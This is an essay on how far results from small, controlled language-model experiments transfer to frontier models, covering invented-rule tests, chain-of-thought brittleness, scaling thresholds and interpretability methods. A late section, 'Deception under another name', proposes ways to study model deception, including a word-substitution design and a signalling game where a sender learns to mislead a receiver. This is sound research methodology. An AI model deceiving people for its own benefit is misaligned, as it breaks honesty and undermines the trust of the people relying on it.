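Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found a different obstacle. They gave language models an invented-rule test with made-up endings. In one prompt, "small" adds -il to a word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations:

- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
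- big one zud = zud-or-um

The model has to complete "big many wug". The right answer is wug-or-nak. A model that copies the endings of the nearest example, "big one zud", will write wug-or-um. Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't learn them in advance.

Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six the copy, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, tended to copy, while Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion, combined the endings correctly.

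Yang and colleagues then trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that mostly copied, on another billion tokens. In one version, 3% of the new text was synthetic documents that defined endings and asked for combinations of them. This version wrote the missing form correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a version given only ordinary text. On five other tasks that also involve combining rules, no score changed by more than 3 percentage points.

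None of those five tasks had met the standard the researchers set in advance for a valid test, so the lack of change is weak evidence. A better test used five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones on the synthetic documents. All five then wrote the missing form at least 91% of the time, but none met the researchers' criterion for improvement on other tasks. Llama 3.1 gained 12 points on one task but lost 7 on another, and OLMo-2 lost between 17 and 22 points on the second.

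The skill wasn't tied to particular words, since it carried over to versions of the puzzle that used short codes or endings from Southern Quechua, a language of the Andes. Gains from a different kind of training also carried over, within limits. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary documents as exercises that defined a label, term or rule and then asked a question about it. After training on these exercises, SmolLM2-1.7B became better at sorting texts under made-up labels, by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three collections it had not practised on, but no better at the puzzle with endings.

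These experiments test whether a skill transfers from one task to another within a model, not whether findings from small models hold in large ones. But clean-room researchers depend on both. Someone who trains a small model to combine endings usually hopes to learn about combining in general. If a broadly trained model with 8 billion parameters can master the endings without improving at related tasks, then success with the endings is a narrower achievement than the word "composition" suggests.

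### What a toy world can show about chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a clean-room design to argue that this is much less like reasoning than it looks. Their conclusion about large models is open to dispute because it depends on how much a small, controlled experiment can show about them.

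The models were trained from scratch on strings of letters and two operations, the rot-13 cipher and moving the first letter to the end. Each problem named two operations, and the model had to write the string after the first and then the final answer. For example, applying rot-13 to CAT gives PNG, and moving the first letter to the end then gives NGP.

When the test used the same combinations as the training, the models got everything right. With new combinations, the results were very different:

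| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except moving twice | Move, then move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rot-13 twice | Rot-13, then rot-13 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rot-13, then move | Move, then rot-13 | 0% | 100% |

The second row concerns the concept of an inverse. Rot-13 undoes itself, so applying it twice to CAT should give PNG and then CAT again. The models got the first step right but failed to return to the original string. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar combination from training, which here was rot-13 followed by a move.

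The last row shows the opposite error. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that applied them in the familiar order would write the wrong step and still reach the right answer. Checking only the final answers would have given it a perfect score.

Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they changed other features of the problems. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length they had trained on. Adding, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy. They conclude that chain of thought works on problems close to the training data and becomes "a brittle mirage" beyond it. They apply this to language models in general, arguing that performance depends on distance from the training data rather than the model's design or size.

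Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, using two designs, and found the same pattern throughout. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and report similar trends.

But they made the models larger without making the training world more varied. Even the largest model trained from scratch was trained on at most three of the four possible combinations, so nothing in its training favoured a general method for combining operations over a separate recipe for each of the three cases. Hill and colleagues' agents also failed with six examples of "not" but mostly succeeded with a hundred. A more informative experiment would use dozens of operations, hold out some combinations from training and check whether the failure persists.

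Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect that it would not. In one experiment they trained SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, on documents that required only combinations they had already shown. In two such runs, the model still learned to write missing combinations, 65% and 77% of the time. The model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, so this doesn't show what a model trained from scratch would do. But it is evidence against the idea that transformers in general can only repeat combinations they were trained to write.

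The fine-tuned models don't settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues report that these models answered the problems at random before fine-tuning, so their later answers may reflect what narrow fine-tuning teaches rather than how they reason about problems their original training prepared them for.

The paper also offers a theorem about the error on test problems:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√( log(1/δ) / 2n )

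R_test is the expected error on the test problems, R̂_train is the average error on the training problems, B is the largest possible error, and n is the number of training problems. Δ measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the error, so it can guarantee success when Δ is small but can't predict failure when Δ is large. If none of the test combinations occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. Since no error can exceed B, the theorem is then consistent with any result, even a model that solves every new combination, so the evidence for brittleness has to come from the experiments.

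The idea is also hard to apply to a frontier model, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the training data is undisclosed and outsiders can't calculate how far a new problem is from it. If such a model solves an unfamiliar problem, a defender of the theory can always reply that something similar must have been in the data. Successes and failures in large models can't test the theory without an independent measure of distance.

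Well-formed steps are not enough to show that a model reached its answer by following them, and this part of the finding depends much less on scale. In the experiments, some models wrote a correct step and a wrong answer, and others did the reverse.

### "Setting your own homework"

In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen raises a broader objection to toy problems. A researcher who believes the mind works by logical inference will tend to design a small task structured like a logic problem. A system built for logic then does well on it, and the researcher counts this as support for the theory. Lampinen calls this "setting your own homework", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Daan Wierstra. He is writing about models of the human mind, but the argument applies equally to clean-room tests of AI.

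Even if a task is fair to every system that attempts it, the best solution to one problem may differ from the best solution to a thousand. A mind has to decide when to use strict logic and when a looser method will do, and a task that contains only logic problems never requires that decision. Similarly, in a study of planetary orbits, Liu and colleagues got a model to represent Newton's force by limiting the model to the two latest positions.

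Lampinen admits that he has designed tests alongside the methods he expected to pass them. He still considers toy problems a useful starting point, but recommends that researchers either keep the test fixed while they compare solutions or keep the solution fixed while they try new tests. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue for developing models that can perform natural tasks and deriving simpler theories from them.

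Experimenters can use natural material and still keep control. Lampinen points to experiments in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The pictures start from natural images, but the experimenter decides which cues conflict. Lampinen also mentions methods of searching for the variables of a simple causal model inside the activations of a large network, which would link the small theory directly to the large system.

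A reader who commented on the post objected that Lampinen had misunderstood what controlled stimuli are for. Most participants in psychology experiments already have a lifetime of varied experience. An artificial stimulus helps identify which solution the brain has already found, and isn't meant to replace that experience. If people and a network both recognise photographs but respond differently when an experimenter alters one feature, they are probably using different methods. A test made only of natural photographs might never reveal this.

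The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a controlled test doesn't require controlled training. Lampinen's argument is strongest against models trained only on the toy problem. The commenter defends simple tests for systems with broad experience, such as the puzzle with invented endings. That puzzle is highly artificial, but the models tested on it were trained on trillions of tokens, and its two possible answers distinguish copying from combining.

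The commenter's reply is therefore a better defence of invented-rule tests than of training from scratch. Even for invented-rule tests, it resolves only part of Lampinen's worry, because the experimenter still chooses which methods the test can tell apart. If the main candidates are wug-or-nak and wug-or-um, the answers of a model that uses a third method will look like one of those two or like noise.

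### Effects that appear only above a certain scale

Biologists face a similar problem when they extrapolate from disease in mice to disease in humans. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott discusses whether language models could serve the same purpose in research on human language. He points out that researchers can learn about human vision from rats because rats have a visual system, even though it differs from ours. They can't study human language this way, since rats have no known counterpart to it. Likewise, researchers can use a small model to study an ability of a large one only if the small model has that ability too.

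Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding family trees to the training text helps a model answer questions like the one about Dan's birth year. If small models score 33% with the family trees and 33% without them, the estimated effect is τ = 33 − 33 = 0. That could mean that family trees don't help, or that no model of that size can answer such questions, whatever its training text contains, and the family trees would make a large difference in a bigger model. König and colleagues noted this risk in proxy experiments with smaller models. Repeating the small experiment would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

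The amount of training can create such a threshold as well as the number of parameters. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. To see what controlled the answer, they blocked the model's attention to particular words in the prompt. The abilities appeared in this order:

| Tokens of pretraining | What changed |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion | The requested word ("many") began to affect the answer more than the ending in the nearest example |
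| About 1.5 to 1.8 trillion | The model began to choose the right form from four options more often than by guessing |
| About 3.6 trillion | The model began to write the right form without options |

After 300 billion tokens of training, the model still copied. Pythia-12B's published training ends at that point, so its preference for copying may partly reflect how early its training stopped. The threshold also varies between models. Comma, another model with 7 billion parameters, started to choose correctly after about 660 billion tokens, while OLMoE had not done so after 5 trillion. The content of the training text or the design of the network must therefore matter too.

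A short training run may also help explain why LittleLearner, the model limited to elementary-school text, gained nothing from worked examples above grade 5. It had trained on only 88 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B was still copying the nearest example at that point in its training.

Some apparent thresholds partly result from how an ability is measured. If a model must get three parts of a word right and gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole word correctly only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). At 90% accuracy on each part, it will do so 73% of the time. A steady improvement can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Researchers who score the parts separately, or who measure which words in the prompt control the answer, may see the beginnings of an ability in models that still fail the test as a whole.

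Researchers can also lower the threshold by adding examples of the skill to the training data, as Allen-Zhu did with his small models. They can then compare network designs on skills that even his largest models had barely begun to learn from web text. But this tests how quickly a network learns the skill from direct practice rather than whether the skill develops from ordinary text, and the two processes can differ. In OLMo-2-7B, roughly a trillion tokens separated the change in what controlled the answer from the rise in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the puzzle, both changes happened within the first 20 steps.

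## How far does a result from one design count as evidence in the other?

A result from a small model is weak evidence about a frontier model unless something connects the two. People are also too quick to treat a frontier model's fluent answers as evidence of how AI systems acquire concepts. Each inference is missing a premise that experiments can sometimes supply.

### From a small model to a frontier model

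*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on artificial languages that break the patterns of human ones. The paper compares GPT-2 to a laboratory mouse and claims that well-tested results "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because GPT-2's architecture is representative. But it also predicts that far more powerful models will show the effect less clearly, since they could master such languages by memorization alone. If so, applying the GPT-2 result to a frontier model would often give wrong predictions.

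The missing premise is that the frontier model resembles the small one in whatever caused the result. A shared architecture does not guarantee this. König and colleagues cite several studies in which predictions from small models held only while the mix of pretraining data stayed the same, and a clean-room experiment replaces that mix entirely. They add that small models alone can't establish whether a result will hold at a larger scale. Generalizing from one large model to another requires the same premise. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that findings about GPT-4 do not automatically apply to Llama or Claude.

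The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection to an earlier part of Allen-Zhu's research. Allen-Zhu and three colleagues had trained a small transformer on synthetic word problems whose arithmetic started again at 0 after 22, so that 17 + 13 = 7. The model solved 99% of them and almost always avoided unnecessary steps. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, replied that the problems were nothing like real ones, and that a success shows only that a large language model "might be able to do it". That is a fair statement of what the experiment supports, but it is still worth knowing that a transformer can learn to find the shortest solution, which Davis accepts.

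Drawing a conclusion from a small model's failure requires the same premise, and the failure may have causes that disappear in larger models. One is poorly chosen training settings, such as how much each step changes the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried randomly chosen settings at several model sizes. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result for that size, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries only a few settings on a tiny model may therefore mistake bad tuning for an inability to learn.

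In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubted that the results of the letter-puzzle study by Zhao and colleagues, which came from a model with about 600,000 parameters, would hold for one with billions. The later version of the study partly addresses this by including larger models. Using larger models does not address his other objection, that the puzzles require only a fixed calculation, whereas reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another.

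Another reason the model failures Zhao and colleagues reported are hard to extend to frontier models is that a model in their study quickly learned a missing combination of operations when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data for further training. Many kinds of problem may reach that share of a frontier model's training data. If so, the failures would apply only to problems almost entirely absent from that data.

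### From fluent answers to the source of a concept

If a frontier model explains what a promise is and judges unusual cases well, its answers are no evidence that the transformer architecture, or training to predict the next token, yields the concept without human examples. The model's training text contained a great many promises and discussions of them, so the answers don't show whether it would have acquired the concept from text that had neither.

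The debate about inborn grammatical knowledge involves a similar inference. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several papers that treat a network's success with grammar as evidence in that debate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims that people often conflate. The strong claim is that a learner without such knowledge could not acquire grammar from data even in principle, and language models seriously challenge it. The weaker claim is only that such a learner could not acquire grammar from what children actually hear, so the models' success leaves it open.

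If a frontier model grasps "promise", then a system of its kind can acquire the concept from text that includes human examples. That result doesn't show which parts of the text were necessary.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much each kind of result should change someone's mind. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a model grasps "inverse". In a natural-language test, the model would pass with probability 0.9 if it grasps the concept and 0.6 if it doesn't. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

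P(grasp | pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

An invented-rule test on the same model is harder. The model would pass it with probability 0.5 if it grasps the concept and only 0.05 if it doesn't. The results are:

| Test | Chance of a pass with grasp | Chance of a pass without grasp | Probability of grasp after a pass | Probability of grasp after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
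| Natural language | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Invented rules | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Passing the invented-rule test is stronger evidence that a model grasps the concept than passing the natural-language test, because a model without the concept would rarely pass it. But a model that grasps the concept might still fail on invented rules because of a slip or awkward tokens. It should handle ordinary wording easily, so failing the natural-language test is stronger evidence that it lacks the concept.

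Now suppose the 0.91 concerns a small model instead, and the researcher wants to know about a frontier model. Suppose also that the frontier model has the concept with probability 0.6 if the small one does and 0.45 if it doesn't. Before the test, the estimate for the frontier model was

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.525

After the small model passes, it becomes

0.6 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.59

A result that almost settles whether the small model grasps the concept barely changes the estimate for the large one. Even certainty that the small model grasps it would raise that estimate only to 0.6. If the link were stronger, the large model's probability of grasping the concept might be 0.9 when the small model does and 0.15 when it doesn't. The estimate would still start at 0.525, but the same result would raise it to 0.83. A researcher who cares about frontier models may therefore gain more by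 studying the link than by improving the test of the small model.

The calculation assumes that once we know whether the small model has the concept, its test result is no further evidence about the frontier model. This can be false. For example, if the small model passed after very little training, the concept may be easy to learn, which is a further reason to expect the frontier model to have it.

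### Strengthening the link

The most direct way to supply the premise is to run the same task in both settings. A researcher could train a small transformer on the knitting strings, then explain the rules to a frontier model and give it the same test strings. Comparing the models' errors is more informative than comparing their scores. If both wrongly accept kpKP, they may share the shortcut of counting letters. Both settings also need the same controls, which did not happen in the orbit study.

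Researchers can also train a series of models of intermediate sizes. Lourie and colleagues used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to fit a formula of the kind known as a scaling law:

L(p, d) = ε + A / pᵅ + B / dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. As p and d grow, the loss falls towards ε. Lourie and colleagues checked the formula on models with 67 to 134 million parameters and kept models with 268 million for the final test. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no reliable pattern. With 64 they saw a rough pattern, and with 256 the predictions were accurate.

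Researchers who can predict a model's loss can't necessarily predict whether it will grasp a concept. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they trained on the same data. That evidence may support inferences between two sizes of model trained on web text, but not from a model trained on letter strings to one trained on web text. Lourie and colleagues also cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that some benchmarks have thresholds of the kind described earlier. Researchers should therefore score the concept test itself at every size, and predict the largest model's score before they measure it.

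Experiments on small networks usually differ from large-scale pretraining in more than size. Much of this research concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, current studies have not shown that numerical conclusions from these experiments transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. The two settings also differ in how much data they use and how many times they repeat it. A series of experiments meant to connect them would have to vary these features as well as size.

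None of this shows where a large model's concept came from. For that, researchers need matched twins such as talkie and its modern counterpart.

### Looking for the same mechanism

A small model can also suggest a mechanism to look for in a large one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Take a network with two inputs that should answer "true" only if both are true. The proposed algorithm stores the inputs in separate variables, V₁ and V₂, and then combines them. The search works as follows:

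1. Choose a base input, such as (false, true), and a source input, such as (true, true).
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if V₁ took its value from the source. Both variables would then be true, so the answer would change from "false" to "true".
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations in one layer.
4. Rotate the activations, which describes the same state along new axes. This matters because a variable may be spread over many neurons.
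5. Replace the base's coordinates for V₁ with the source's, rotate back and let the network finish.
6. Compare the network's answer with the one from step 2. Over many pairs of inputs, adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
7. Count how often they agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In symbols, the exchange in step 5 is

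h′ = R⁻¹( P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s )

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, and R is the rotation. P₁ keeps only the coordinates for V₁, and P₀ keeps all the others.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network writes false as 0 and true as 1, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two results and subtracts 1.8. It outputs "true" if the total is positive. The base (0, 1) produces activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first activation from the source to the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false", and the algorithm seems to be the wrong description of it. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before copying, the copy changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives a total of 0.08, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm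 predicts, because it keeps the two inputs separate but spreads each across both neurons.

Geiger and colleagues then used DAS to study the concept "same". They trained a small network from scratch to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D. With DAS, an algorithm that first checks each pair reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% when the search was limited to groups of neurons. To test whether the variable for "the left pair matches" was just a record of the objects, they looked for the first object inside it. Accuracy was 51%, about chance, so the network evidently represented sameness separately from the objects. They measured accuracy on the same pairs they used to fit the rotation, so a test on new pairs would make the result more secure.

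They also studied BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". DAS again reached 100%, this time for an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other. But this variable could be split almost perfectly into records of the two words. At that point BERT was representing the words rather than the relation between them, although it may have computed the relation later. Two models can therefore both get a perfect score for a proposed mechanism and still differ in an important way.

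In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Two algorithms that compare the price with one or both limits matched Alpaca's behaviour in at least 85% of exchanges. Two others, including one that measures the distance from the midpoint, matched it in only about 72%, although all four algorithms solve the task. Wu and colleagues warn that when DAS finds no match, the search itself may have failed.

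*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that methods like DAS need a candidate algorithm to start from. A clean-room model is a good source of candidates because researchers can study it in detail. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) suggests that mechanisms may recur across models. It found that a single direction in the activations controlled subject-verb agreement in six language models whose sizes span two orders of magnitude. However, all six were trained on natural text, so the result is evidence of recurrence across model sizes, not between a clean-room model and a broadly trained one.

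A match also means little if the search is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with more powerful transformations and reached a 100% match even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted search can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the large model. If it succeeds there too, the match is no evidence of a learned mechanism.

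### When agreement adds little

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that one model passes both the natural-language test and the invented-rule test. If a model without the concept would pass each test for unrelated reasons, we can multiply the two likelihood ratios. The natural-language pass is 1.5 times as likely with grasp as without (0.9 / 0.6), and the invented-rule pass is ten times as likely (0.5 / 0.05). Together they raise the odds that the model grasps the concept from even to 15 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

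Passing two natural-language tests would give a probability of 0.69 on the same assumption. If every model that passes one also passes the other, the second pass adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.60. This would happen if the second test were a light rewording of the first and models could pass both using the same shortcut.

Tests from different designs can share a weakness too. A probe on a small model and DAS on a large one may both assume that each concept lies along a direction in the activations, and both may go wrong if it does not. Similarly, if a researcher tests "inverse" in both settings only with neighbouring letters that cancel, both models could pass by using a rule about letter pairs that would not help them undo a cipher. Before counting agreement as extra support, it helps to ask whether one mistaken assumption could have produced both results.

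Researchers can partly check for this by giving both tests to a network trained to use a known shortcut. If it passes both, the tests share that weakness. Its pass rate also gives some idea of how often a model without the concept would pass. The calculation above used a made-up number for this rate.

If the original model passes the natural-language test but fails the invented-rule test, the probability is 0.44, close to its starting value. The researcher then has to find out why the results differ, for example by giving the model the same invented rules in easier spelling.

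### Deception under another name

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to behave dangerously so they can study the behaviour. Their prompts and training examples may contain words such as "goal", "lie" and "deceive". If the model then misleads someone, it might have learned that doing so helps it achieve its aim, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story in which characters with secret goals lie.

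For this purpose, an agent deceives if it sends a false signal because the receiver's mistake will benefit it. A researcher can replace "deceive" with an arbitrary symbol, such as "plim", and separately vary whether misleading the receiver pays. Here are two possible sets of results, again invented, for how often the model sends misleading messages:

| Word in the prompt | Result A: misleading pays | Result A: it does not pay | Result B: misleading pays | Result B: it does not pay |
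|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceive" | 60% | 55% | 60% | 5% |
| "Plim" | 10% | 8% | 55% | 5% |

In result A, the behaviour depends on the word and hardly at all on the benefit. Only result B would support the claim that the model deceives because deception is beneficial, since there the behaviour depends on the benefit and persists when the word changes.

Even result B would not show that the model could deceive without human examples. A broadly trained model can recognise an opportunity to lie whatever words the prompt uses, just as it can read "morv" as "undo". Ruling out this explanation requires agents that have never been exposed to human language.

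A signalling game could give one agent a reason to deceive and the other a reason to keep trusting it. A sender sees whether a hidden light is on or off, and a receiver guesses from the sender's signal. In 80% of rounds, both agents gain if the guess is right. In the other 20%, the sender gains if the guess is wrong, and only the sender knows which kind of round it is. A receiver that trusts the signals will be right 80% of the time even if the sender misleads it whenever the sender would gain from a wrong guess, compared with 50% if it ignored the signals.

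If the sender learned to do this, then deceptive signals can arise without human stories about lying. But the sender might have learned only to switch its two signals in certain rounds, with no grasp of what makes a signal misleading. The experimenter could check by pairing the sender with a receiver that reads the signals the other way round, and letting the sender watch a few of that receiver's guesses. A sender that grasps deception would then send whichever signal produces the wrong guess, while one that has learned only to switch signals would help this receiver guess correctly in the rounds where it switches.

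Success in this game would still be weak evidence about why a frontier model misleads someone. Researchers with access to the model's weights could use DAS to look for a variable that tracks whether the receiver will be misled, and check whether it works the same way in a game with arbitrary signals and in a conversation that mentions lying. If the variable works only in the conversation, the finding depends on human associations. The finding would still matter in practice, since people will use the model in conversations full of words like "lying", but it would not support a general claim about deception.

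### Which design answers which question

The three questions from the beginning call for different designs:

| Question | Design that can answer it | Claim that a clear result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Can this kind of system learn the concept? | A model trained from scratch on known data, with tests that exclude shortcuts and, where possible, an intervention | A network of this type can learn this version of the concept from this data. A failure permits a claim only about the sizes, settings and data tried. |
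| Did this training produce the system's grasp of the concept? | Matched twins that differ only in the ingredient under study | At this size, the ingredient changed the score on a test of the concept by τ. |
| Does this deployed system grasp the concept? | New tests of that system with altered wording and invented rules, plus interventions if its weights are available | This version of the system applies the concept to new material under the conditions tested. The result does not show where the concept came from. |
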